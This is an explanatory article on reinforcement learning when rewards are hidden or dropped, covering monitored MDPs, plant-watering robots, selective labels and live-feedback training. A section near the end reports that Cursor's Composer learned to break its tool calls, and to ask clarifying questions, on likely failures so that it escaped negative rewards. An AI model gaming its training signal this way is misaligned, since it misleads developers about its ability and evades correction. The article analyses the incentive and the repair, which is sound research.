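$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\big(r^E_t + r^M_t\big)$$

This sum contains the environment reward, not the observed one. Suppose vacuuming the kitchen earns 1 and calling the owner subtracts 0.2. A robot that vacuums and calls sees the 1 and totals 0.8. If it vacuums without calling, the reward is hidden but the total is 1. The best policy is to vacuum and not call, but the robot has to call a few times to learn that.

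An ordinary MDP is the special case of a monitored MDP in which the monitor always shows the reward, without penalizing the agent for seeing it. Unlike the agent in a partially observed MDP, which sees its rewards but not the whole state, the agent in a monitored MDP sees the state and can explore but does not always see the reward for its actions. Monitored MDPs also differ from problems with sparse rewards, where a zero is the actual reward, because an unseen reward could have any value.

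The most similar setting is active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can accept a penalty to see its reward. According to Parisi and colleagues, work on active RL had assumed that the agent simply chooses whether to ask, that the penalty is constant, and that asking always reveals the true reward. With a monitor, these assumptions may not hold. A robot may have to drive to a room with a sensor to see its reward, or a request may fail because the owner is asleep. In the general form, the monitor can also alter the reward it shows. Most of the results below exclude that by assuming a *truthful* monitor, which shows either $r^E$ or a blank.

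### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless cases

Every monitored MDP with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards has an optimal policy, because the environment reward exists even when nobody sees it. An agent may still have no way to find that policy. Parisi and colleagues make this precise by asking which worlds the agent could tell apart. They take monitored MDPs with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, and call two of them indistinguishable if, under every policy, both produce every possible record of states, actions and observed rewards with the same probability. Let $[m]$ be all the worlds that are indistinguishable from $m$, and $\Pi^*_{m'}$ the optimal policies of world $m'$. Then $m$ is solvable if

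$$\bigcap_{m' \in [m]} \Pi^*_{m'} \neq \varnothing$$

A problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every world the agent might be in. Otherwise, it is unsolvable. An unsolvable problem is hopeless if the agent cannot rule out any environment reward function, as when the monitor never shows the agent a reward.

Many cases fall between solvable and hopeless. In one of the paper's small grids, the agent can see the reward of every cell except one. The best policy crosses that cell if its reward is +1 and avoids it if its reward is −1, so no single policy is best in both cases. The agent can still learn that walking to a visible +1 is better than wandering over cells with zero reward.

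A problem can still be solvable by this definition when a reward is hidden. Suppose the robot starts every round by leaving its dock, has no other option there, and never sees the reward for leaving. That reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Parisi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the optimal policy in any finite monitored MDP that meets three conditions. The agent can get from any joint state to any other, every environment reward eventually becomes visible if the agent explores forever, and the monitor is truthful. Their algorithm keeps a table $\hat R(s^E, a^E)$ with the average of the rewards seen so far for each environment state and action, and puts that average into the Q-learning update whether or not the current reward is visible:

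$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,\hat R(s^E,a^E) + r^M + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the joint state and action. The table is a simple reward model. Because it ignores the monitor's state, a score the robot receives for spilling water in front of its owner also applies to spills that nobody sees. As the averages approach the true means, the update becomes ordinary Q-learning and the standard proof applies.

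### Counting a blank as zero, or skipping it

A programmer who finds blanks in a reward log will probably try something simpler first, such as replacing each blank with a zero. In the paper's 3×3 grid, the agent earns 1 at the goal and −10 on penalty cells, and it can pay 0.2 on any step to see its reward. The zero rule gives it the following incentives:

| Step | True reward | Counted if the agent asks | Counted if it does not ask |
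|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Crossing an ordinary cell | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Crossing a penalty cell | −10 | −10.2 | 0 |

The agent gains from asking for its reward only on the step into the goal, and a penalty isn't counted if the agent doesn't ask about it. In the experiment, the agent walked over penalty cells unmonitored and asked for its reward as it reached the goal. Ignoring discounting, a route over one penalty cell counts as +0.8 but is worth −9.2 with the penalty included.

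Assigning a different number to the missing reward doesn't fix the problem. If a missing reward counts as −10, even an ordinary step looks better with monitoring than without, so the agent has a reason to keep asking to be monitored forever. Parisi and colleagues tried several values, and all performed poorly.

The other shortcut is to skip the update whenever the reward is blank. This avoids inventing a reward, but it also discards what the agent did see, including the next state and the fact that not asking carried no penalty. The estimates for unmonitored actions therefore stay at their starting values. In the grid, the agent ended up asking on every step. In a version where a button turns the monitor on and off, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off, because it had learned nothing about those states.

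Parisi and colleagues also tried keeping separate values for environment and monitor rewards. That worked when the agent could ask for its reward, but not in the grid with the button. When the agent chose the action with the highest combined value, it kept bumping into a wall in one corner. When it gave the environment values priority, it never went to switch the monitor off. Only the agent with the reward model found the best policy in all three grids. An agent that always saw its rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

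### Watering plants

A table of average rewards works only in a small environment. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table with a neural network and tested the approach on a simulated robot that waters plants.

The robot moves around a 10×10 room with eight plants in random positions. Each plant is fully dry, partly dry or wet, and all start fully dry. On each step the robot can move in one of four directions, water or stay put. The reward is 1 for watering a plant that is not yet wet, −1 for watering a wet plant and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. On each step there is a 5% chance that one random plant dries by a level, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The positions and dryness levels give more than $10^{21}$ possible states, far too many for a table, so a reward network predicts $r^E$ and a second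 network learns the Q-values from those predictions.

In the first experiment, the robot can ask to see its reward on any step, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. The best policy is to water properly and never ask, but the robot learns nothing unless it asks at the start. Over 10 seeds (runs with different random starting conditions), the robot with the reward model asked often early on, then stopped, and its return came close to the best possible. Under the zero rule, the robot kept asking all the time, while under the skip rule, it asked only when it watered.

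This is roughly the reverse of what happened in the 3×3 grid, where the skip rule led to constant asking and the zero rule to asking only when the reward was good. The values in the table favour the grid's pattern, because watering a dry plant counts as 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without, while asking at any other time only lowers the count. Mohammedalamen and Bowling do not explain the difference, and the scores from their tuning runs make it more puzzling. The best area under the training curve was 20.0 for the reward model, 14.3 for the zero rule and −0.9 for the skip rule, although a 0.2 penalty on all 100 steps should take about 12.7 off the discounted return. These results are a poor basis for predicting how either shortcut will fail in a new task. But both studies found that the shortcuts leave an agent asking for supervision it could do without, and that a reward model can prevent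 this.

When training with the reward model continued past about 6 million steps, the robot's return fell and the robot began asking again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn after long training, but they call the evidence preliminary.

### Guessing rewards the agent never saw

In the second experiment, the agent can no longer choose to ask for the reward. The monitor always shows the reward in the left half of the room and never in the right half, as if the owner had put sensors in only part of the flat. The problem is unsolvable by the formal definition, since the agent never learns whether plants on the right should get water at all. The robot with the reward model watered them anyway, and did about as well there as on the left. The robot with the zero rule neglected the plants on the right and often spilled water on the floor.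 The robot with the skip rule watered some of them but avoided those near the walls.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure how well the reward network extrapolates by comparing its mean squared error on hidden and visible rewards:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - r^E)^2 \,\big|\, \hat r^E = \bot\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - r^E)^2 \,\big|\, \hat r^E = r^E\big]}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the network predicts equally well in both places. In the half-monitored room it was 1.004 ± 0.013.

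They then put four cacti in the unmonitored half, alongside four ordinary plants. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, which the robot never observes. Its input does distinguish cacti from plants, with the code [0, 1, 1] for cacti and [1, 1, 0] for plants. The robot still watered the cacti about as often as the plants, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralisation. The error ratio in this experiment was 2.05 × 10⁹.

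That number is less informative than it looks. Its reported uncertainty is ±6.83 × 10¹³, over 30,000 times the estimate, because the denominator is almost zero. If the network predicts +1 for watering a cactus and the truth is −1, the squared error is 4. Dividing 4 by a thousandth or by a billionth gives very different ratios for the same mistake. The ratio also rises as the network gets better at predicting the visible rewards, while the cacti fare no worse. The error on the cacti is better evidence, and it stayed high throughout training.

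The robot succeeded in the half-monitored room and failed with the cacti by making the same kind of guess. Nothing in the training data showed that plants on the right needed water. If the owner had filled that half with plastic plants, the robot would have seen the same rewards and watered them too. A neural network picks one of the indistinguishable worlds based on which things look similar, and it guesses correctly when things that look similar also have similar rewards.

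### Trusting the worst predictions

One way to catch bad guesses is to train many reward networks from different random starting points. They will tend to agree about objects they have seen and may disagree about new ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 and combined them with a method called *k*-of-*N*. The algorithm draws $N$ networks at random, sorts their predictions from lowest to highest, and averages the lowest $k$:

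$$\hat R_{k\text{-of-}N}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat R_{(j)}(s,a)$$

It repeats the draw many times and uses the average result as the policy's reward. With $k = N$ this is a plain average of the networks, and a smaller $k$ makes the policy more cautious. Suppose ten networks predict between 0.9 and 1 for watering a familiar plant. Even the lowest prediction is high enough for the robot to water it. If their predictions for a strange plant are spread evenly from −0.8 to 1, the average of all ten is +0.1, so watering is still slightly better than leaving the plant alone. The average of the lowest five is −0.4, so a robot using that average leaves the plant alone.

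They tested this in a "botanical garden". Its monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot could learn about both. The unmonitored half also had four plants of kinds that never appeared in the monitored half. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 seeds:

| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
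| Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New plant [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New plant [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New plant [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot with a single reward model often watered the new kind coded [1, 0, 0], probably because that code is the exact opposite of a cactus's, which made it look like a "super-plant". The most cautious policy watered this kind about four-fifths less, and watered the ordinary plants more than the single-model robot did. No policy watered the other two new kinds.

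Averaging ten networks cut the figure from 4.01 to 1.23, about 85% of the total reduction. Choosing the worst predictions lowered it further, to 0.75. The starting figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. An engineer with little computing power might reasonably begin with a plain average and see how much is left to fix.

Caution also has a downside that this experiment cannot measure, because the experiment counts less watering of the new plants as the better outcome. That is right if they are cacti but wrong if they are ferns that need water. The method also depends on the networks making different predictions. If all 500 make the same wrong prediction about an unseen object, the lowest prediction is wrong too. The botanical garden doesn't test that case for cacti, since the robot had already seen the penalty for watering them in the monitored half.

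### Why optimism stalls

A reward model can only learn from rewards that the agent observes. Many exploration methods use optimism to make the agent seek them out. The agent starts with high estimates for actions it has not tried, takes the action with the highest estimate, and lowers that estimate if the reward is lower than expected. After enough trials, only good actions still have high estimates.

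Optimistic exploration requires the agent to see its rewards, because they correct its initially high estimates. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end and can see what the coins are worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent begins with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the small one because it is closer. It doesn't see the coin's value, so it keeps its high estimate and takes the small coin again the next time. Pushing the button would reveal that the large coin is worth more, but the agent already rates both coins highly and sees only a penalty in pushing it.

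Making the rewards less sparse doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every empty cell shows a penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin, which should guide the agent toward that coin. The agent still goes left, because reaching the small coin ends the penalties sooner.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploring from maximizing reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each joint state. At time $t$ it finds the least-tried state-action pair, with count $N$, and heads for it if $\log t / N$ exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 1, the agent at step 10,000 seeks out any pair it has tried fewer than 10 times, and at step 1,000,000 any pair it has tried fewer than 14 times. It therefore explores less and less but never stops. To reach the chosen pair, it learns a separate set of values from a reward of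 1 for arriving, which it can always calculate itself.

In tests over 100 seeds, only this method learned the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every small world and with every monitor. One monitor hid nonzero rewards at random half the time, which was enough to make the optimistic agent settle on poor policies. When the agent could see every reward and nothing was random, optimism worked very well, as the theory predicts.

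### Preparing for the worst case

Visiting everything is a sound plan if every reward eventually appears. If some never do, the agent needs another definition of success. The usual proposal is the minimax-optimal policy, which does best in the worst world the agent could be in:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{m' \in [m]}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \,\Big|\, \pi, m'\Big]$$

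Here $r_t$ is the sum of the environment and monitor rewards. In practice, the agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has three options. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. Under the minimax policy, the agent takes the gold even when the treasure is on the left.

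The algorithm from Kazemipour and colleagues learns a model of the environment and the monitor and plans with it. A standard optimistic planner adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to each estimated reward, where $N$ is the number of times it has seen that reward. After 100 sightings, the bonus is a tenth of its original size. But if the reward never appears, $N$ doesn't grow and the bonus doesn't shrink, so the agent keeps going back to look. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has never seen and keeps the bonus for the rest.

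That creates the opposite problem. A reward that the monitor shows only occasionally will look terrible until the first sighting, so the agent will stay away and never get one. The algorithm deals with this by setting aside some episodes purely for observing. In these, the agent ignores what actions earn and mainly seeks rewards it has never seen. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, it uses an upper limit on the chance of seeing it next time:

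$$1 - e^{-c/n}$$

The constant $c$ sets the required level of confidence. With $c = 3$, the limit is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent gradually stops pursuing rewards that probably never appear. In the experiments, the number of observing episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the agent spends almost all its time following the policy based on worst-case assumptions.

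Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the longest episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can appear at all. If the monitor works only 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times higher. They also show, in a simpler setting with no sequence of states, that no algorithm can do essentially better than this dependence on $\rho$.

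Their main test is a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells whose reward of −10 never appears. The earlier method from Parisi and colleagues kept visiting those cells because its initial estimates of their value were random and nothing corrected them. The new algorithm learned to avoid them and reach the treasure, even with the monitor that worked 5% of the time. It needed 30% fewer steps when it was told in advance how that monitor worked. On 48 other benchmarks, it did better than the earlier method in 43 and about as well in five. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier method would also eventually find the right policy if it started with pessimistic estimates.

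The hidden cells in that grid were as bad as the algorithm assumed, but the same assumption would do badly in the half-monitored room of the plant-watering study. The lowest reward in that room is −1, and the agent never sees the reward for anything it does on the right. A minimax agent that keeps a table of states would therefore count every step on the right, even standing still, as a loss of 1. It would stay on the left and let half the plants dry out. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot watered them because its network treated plants the same wherever they stood, and for the same reason it might have flooded a room full of plastic ones. It would have seen the same rewards in either case, so the designer has to supply the reason for preferring one policy to the other, for instance by knowing what the owner keeps on the right.

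## When feedback is dropped before training

An agent in a monitored MDP can tell when a reward is missing because it receives a blank in its place. Many deployed systems instead lose the whole record. A filter deletes it, a timer runs out, a user closes the window without rating the answer, or a bank rejects an applicant and so has no repayments to record. The learner trains on the remaining records, which can be a misleading sample even if every reward in them is correct.

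The harm depends on whether the surviving cases have the same average reward as all the cases. Let $O$ be 1 for a case that reaches the training set and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid O=1] - \mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, O)}{P(O=1)}$$

The covariance is positive if cases with high rewards survive more often, negative if they survive less often, and zero if survival is unrelated to reward. If it is zero, the learner only loses data. Otherwise the loss also introduces a bias, and as with any bias in the reward, more records from the same source don't remove it.

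Statisticians call data missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on information recorded for every case. Suppose half of an app's users are on phones and half on computers. Of the phone users, 60% are satisfied and 10% leave a rating. Of the computer users, 80% are satisfied and 50% leave a rating. Within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave one. Overall, 70% of users are satisfied, but 77% of the ratings come from satisfied users, because computer users leave five-sixths of all ratings. An analyst who averages each group's ratings separately and weights the two averages equally gets the correct 70%.

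Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among cases that look alike in the record. Regrouping doesn't help in this case. For example, dissatisfied phone users may be less likely to give feedback than satisfied ones, and the log doesn't record which of the silent users were dissatisfied.

Feedback lost at random does fairly little harm. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made an agent's tools fail at random during training. A 10% failure rate made learning slower and less steady, but hardly changed the agent's final success rate, measured with working tools. These failures interrupted the agent's work rather than deleting its scores, but like randomly lost feedback, they affected good and bad runs alike.

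### When unhappy users stay silent

Suppose a company compares two models by asking users for ratings, and each model has 1,000 users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 700 |
| Satisfied users who respond | 40 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 300 |
| Dissatisfied users who respond | 40 (20%) | 6 (2%) |
| Recorded satisfaction | 50% | 85% |

Model A is ten percentage points better than model B, but the ratings make it look 35 points worse. Perhaps model B's mistakes are harder to notice, or the users they annoy leave without rating it. Using these ratings as rewards would favour whatever model B does that prevents negative ratings. According to ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, which summarises a discussion among Cursor's staff, the team considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons biased towards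 the users who bother to use them.

If the company knows the response rates, it can repair the comparison with inverse-propensity weighting, in which each response counts for one divided by its chance of being there. With $e_i$ as the response rate for cases like $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i O_i\, r_i / e_i}{\sum_i O_i / e_i}$$

Each satisfied response represents 1/0.05 = 20 users. Each dissatisfied response represents 5 users for model A and 50 for model B. Model A's 40 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied responses therefore represent 800 and 200 users, and model B's 35 and 6 represent 700 and 300. This gives the correct satisfaction rates of 80% for model A and 70% for model B.

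The weights have to come from rates measured on the model being evaluated. If the company measured the rates on model A and reused them for model B, it would count 700 satisfied users and only 30 dissatisfied ones, and report 96%, a worse estimate than it would get with no correction. Large weights also magnify noise. One more complaint about model B would lower its estimate from 70% to 67%.

The bigger difficulty is learning the rates. A log records how many users responded, but not how many of the silent ones were dissatisfied. The company needs outside information, such as answers from a random sample of users it pays to respond.

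Weighting also requires everyone to have some chance of responding. Suppose 400 of model A's users have a version with no rating button, and weighting puts satisfaction among the other 600 at 75%, or 450 people. Overall satisfaction could be anything from 45%, if none of the 400 are satisfied, to 85%, if all of them are. More ratings from the other 600 would not narrow this range, and the 400 can't be weighted because a user's weight is one divided by their chance of responding, which here is zero. Subtraction can sometimes fill the gap. If model B's dissatisfied users never responded, but the company knew its total number of users and the 5% response rate of satisfied users, it could infer from 35 good ratings that 700 users were satisfied and the remaining 300 were not.

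### Learning from what users copy

Clicks and copies are more plentiful than ratings, but they leave out even more. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, while one who doesn't may have disliked it or just read it and moved on. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents the observed copy as a product, $Y = Y^* T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. People often copy factual answers and rarely copy casual conversation, so the chance that $T = 1$ varies from answer to answer.

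The paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict whether a user likes an answer and another to predict whether the user would copy an answer they liked. For each answer that nobody copied, it estimates the probabilities of three explanations: disliked by someone who would have copied a good answer, liked by someone who wouldn't copy, or disliked by someone who wouldn't copy. It then trains the reward model on those probabilities. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in users' true preferences that each reward model explained on three datasets.

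| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust (weighting plus predicted values) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting alone helped little because, in these tests, it still counted uncopied answers as disliked. The better reward model also improved training. A 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained with ImplicitRM's scores reached 0.93 on the safety benchmark HarmBench, compared with 0.84 using the simple method.

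The experiment simulated silent users by hiding some of the explicit ratings in its datasets, at rates the researchers chose. They prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but copy data alone can't show whether they are. A copy rate of 20% could mean that all users like an answer and a fifth of them copy it, or that 40% like it and half of those copy it. The data determine only the product of the two rates, so separating them requires an assumption about the rates themselves.

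### Loans, bail and withdrawn treatment

In some settings, an earlier decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it matters in practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk-assessment tools for pre-trial decisions.

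Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, assigns a reward to each decision. Accepting an applicant earns $1-c$ if the applicant succeeds and $-c$ if not. Rejecting one earns 0 and doesn't reveal whether the applicant would have succeeded. With $c = 0.8$, a bank should lend to a group whose repayment rate is above 80%. Suppose 90% of a group would repay, and the bank makes five trial loans and stops lending to the group if fewer than four are repaid. The bank has an 8% chance of rejecting this good group, and it then gets no new repayment records that could correct the mistake. If a group with a repayment rate below 80% passes the trial by luck, it keeps receiving loans, so its defaults soon show up.

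For simplicity, Wei treats all applicants as alike. He proves that a bank that discounts future income does best with a threshold that starts lenient and gets stricter as outcomes accumulate. The best policy for such a bank can be to stop lending to a group for good, even if that leaves it permanently wrong about the group. A bank that maximises its long-run average reward should instead keep accepting some applicants, whatever the earlier outcomes.

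Nobody can add exploration to decisions already made. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give two conditions for correcting for the missing outcomes instead. The decision must be unrelated to the outcome once the analyst accounts for everything that influenced both, and every kind of person must have had some chance of a recorded outcome. In practice, the correction fails when a judge reacts to a defendant's manner in court, because the case file doesn't record that manner and the labels are then missing not at random.

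Their remedy relies on judges differing in leniency and often receiving cases roughly at random. Take two judges with 1,000 similar defendants each. The strict one releases 500, of whom 50 (10%) abscond or reoffend. The lenient one releases 800, of whom 120 (15%) do. The lenient judge therefore releases 300 more defendants and has 70 more who abscond or reoffend, a rate of 23%. Under one further assumption, that is the rate for all defendants.

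The assumption is that the difference in leniency between the judges is unrelated to risk across the traits that the file doesn't show. That is hard to believe if both judges release the safest people first, and Chen and colleagues call it too strong. Without it, they can only estimate a range for the overall failure rate. The lenient judge's 200 detained defendants might all have behaved or all have failed, so the rate lies between 12% and 32%. They then train a classifier to do as well as possible in the worst case within that range.

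The same problem is more serious in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited treatment, or another fatal condition intervened, before anyone could see whether the patient would recover. A model that counts those patients as failures to recover mostly learns when doctors stop treatment. If doctors then rely on its predictions, they stop treatment for similar patients, and the resulting deaths make the predictions look correct.

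Inverse-propensity weighting is hard to justify here, because the decision to stop treatment depends on the prognosis the model is supposed to provide and on bedside impressions that aren't recorded in any database. Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery under continued treatment. Models that agreed better with the experts were generally less accurate on patients with known outcomes. This shows that accuracy on known outcomes isn't enough to choose between models, though it doesn't show which models were better for the uncertain patients, because the experts may be wrong.

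### Feedback after the deadline

A time limit can also turn a missing reward into a false one. The code editor that RLinf modified records a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. If $q$ is the share of suggestions that programmers would eventually accept and $F(10)$ is the share of those acceptances that arrive in time, the logged acceptance rate is $q\,F(10)$.

| Suggestion | Would accept | Accept within 10 seconds, of those | Logged acceptance |
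|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| Whole function | 60% | 70% | 42% |

In this invented example, the whole function is more useful but takes longer to read, so training on the log would favour single lines. Dividing each logged rate by its own $F(10)$ restores the right order. To estimate $F(10)$, an engineer could leave the window open for several minutes on a random sample of suggestions. RLinf's experiments do not measure the size of this effect, because they used a language model's scores instead of real users' responses.

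A longer window delays every update. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, usually gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits its five-hour training cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. A pipeline that stopped waiting for feedback too early would drop the longest tasks from training or, if it followed the ten-second editor's rule, count them all as failures.

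### How Composer came to break its tool calls

The policy has no influence over which feedback goes missing when the cause is the user, the bank or timing. In the case that Jackson and colleagues describe, however, Composer's own actions determined which feedback was missing.

Their method, "real-time RL", trains on live use. Software in the editor translates users' reactions into signals, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens of interaction with the current version into rewards. The team computes an update to all the model's weights and runs the new version through tests, including the company's own CursorBench. If nothing has become much worse, they release it. The cycle is short enough that nearly all the training data come from the version being updated. The signal is noisy, and progress requires large batches.

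In a reported A/B test for Composer 1.5, where different users got different versions, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The first two figures can themselves be skewed by selection. A user who gives up silently sends no dissatisfied message, and more of an agent's edits will survive if it edits only when it is sure to be right. The speed figure doesn't have this weakness, but it doesn't measure quality.

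Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The team originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to emit invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never bring a negative reward. The filter looks like ordinary data cleaning because an invalid call seems to be a glitch.

A policy with two actions is enough to derive the effect. On a hard task it attempts the work with probability $p$, for an expected reward of −0.4, and otherwise breaks the call. Let one parameter set $p$ through a logistic function. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is $1-p$ for an attempt and $-p$ for a broken call. With no baseline, and with broken calls discarded, only attempts contribute to the average update:

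$$p \times (-0.4) \times (1-p) = -0.4\,p(1-p)$$

The update is negative at every $p$ between 0 and 1, so attempts become steadily rarer. If the engineers keep the broken call and score it −1, it adds $(1-p)\times(-1)\times(-p) = +p(1-p)$, and the total becomes

$$-0.4\,p(1-p) + p(1-p) = +0.6\,p(1-p)$$

Attempts now become more common. This is the repair that the team made: they put broken calls back into the data as negative examples.

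The drift begins slowly because the push away from attempting is about 25 times weaker at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. An occasional glitch can therefore look harmless for a while before it spreads.

### What the baseline does

The sign of the effect depends on both the baseline and the filter. With a baseline $b$, each attempt contributes in proportion to $-0.4 - b$, while a discarded call contributes nothing. Discarding an example therefore has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline.

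| Treatment of the broken call | Average push towards attempting | At $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded; no baseline | $-0.4\,p(1-p)$ | −0.100 |
| Discarded; baseline is the average recorded reward on this task (−0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Discarded; baseline is the average over easy and hard tasks (0.2) | $-0.6\,p(1-p)$ | −0.150 |
| Scored −1 in the baseline only | $+0.6\,p(1-p)^2$ | +0.075 |
| Scored −1 in the baseline and the update | $+0.6\,p(1-p)$ | +0.150 |

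The third row assumes that the batch contains as many recorded attempts at easy tasks as at hard ones, and that the easy ones have an average reward of 0.8. On easy tasks the push is +0.6$\,p(1-p)$. The policy would learn to attempt easy tasks and break its calls on hard ones, which is the pattern the Cursor team saw. Their account doesn't specify Composer's baseline, so the pattern could equally have come from the conditions in the first row, where the positive rewards on easy tasks also favour attempting them.

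RLinf's training method uses the raw reward with no baseline, because each request in an editor produces only one answer, with no others to compare it with. If an acceptance counted 1 and a rejection 0, deleting every rejection from the log would leave the average direction of the updates unchanged. If a rejection counted −1 instead, deleting the rejections would remove all the updates that push the model away from bad suggestions.

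Models can also make broken calls when no filter removes them from training. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) kept malformed calls in the run, returned the error message to the model and let it continue. Small models such as Qwen3-4B still often collapsed into malformed calls after about 40 training steps. Jackson and colleagues do not report how often Composer made broken calls before and after the repair. The support for their explanation is the incentive, which the arithmetic supports, and their report that the repair worked.

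Two other methods treat failed calls in opposite ways. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) adds a second advantage to GRPO based on whether a run's tool calls executed, which the tools already report. If every run in a group fails at the task, the usual advantages are zero, but this one still separates runs with clean calls from those with broken ones. It would have penalised Composer's broken calls without anyone noticing them first. *CLEANER* (2026) removes the failures from the training record. When code fails to execute, the model sees the error and writes a correction, and the record keeps only the corrected version. Unlike Cursor's filter, this keeps the task and its final reward, so the model can't avoid a bad score by making a broken call, but training never penalises the broken call itself.

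Composer also avoided the penalty for bad edits by asking clarifying questions. On a risky task, the derivation still applies with a question in place of the discarded call, and the push away from editing has the same form. The repair can't be the same, because a fixed penalty is reasonable for a broken call, which the user almost never wants, whereas a good question may save an hour of wasted work. A question's true reward depends mostly on what happens after the user answers. Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula for the reward function that stabilised the editing rate. The stable rate shows that the drift stopped, but it doesn't show that Composer now asks the right number of questions.

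### Answers cut off at the length limit

Language models that reason at length before answering are sometimes cut off by the training system's length limit. The verifier then finds no final answer and gives a reward of 0. *DAPO* (2025) argues that penalising these truncated answers adds noise, since the reasoning may have been sound but too long. It introduces "overlong filtering", which masks truncated answers so that they don't contribute to the update. This made training more stable and the model more accurate. The paper also proposes an alternative, a mild penalty that grows with length.

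If users will have the same length limit, a truncated answer is useless to them and its reward of 0 is correct. If the limit exists only to save money in training, the reward is missing rather than low, because nobody knows what the full answer would have earned.

A mask can either keep truncated answers in GRPO's group average or remove them. Suppose a group contains one right answer, one wrong answer and two truncated ones.

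| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Each truncated | Total for finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| Masked, but kept in the group average | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +1.15 |
| Masked and left out of the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

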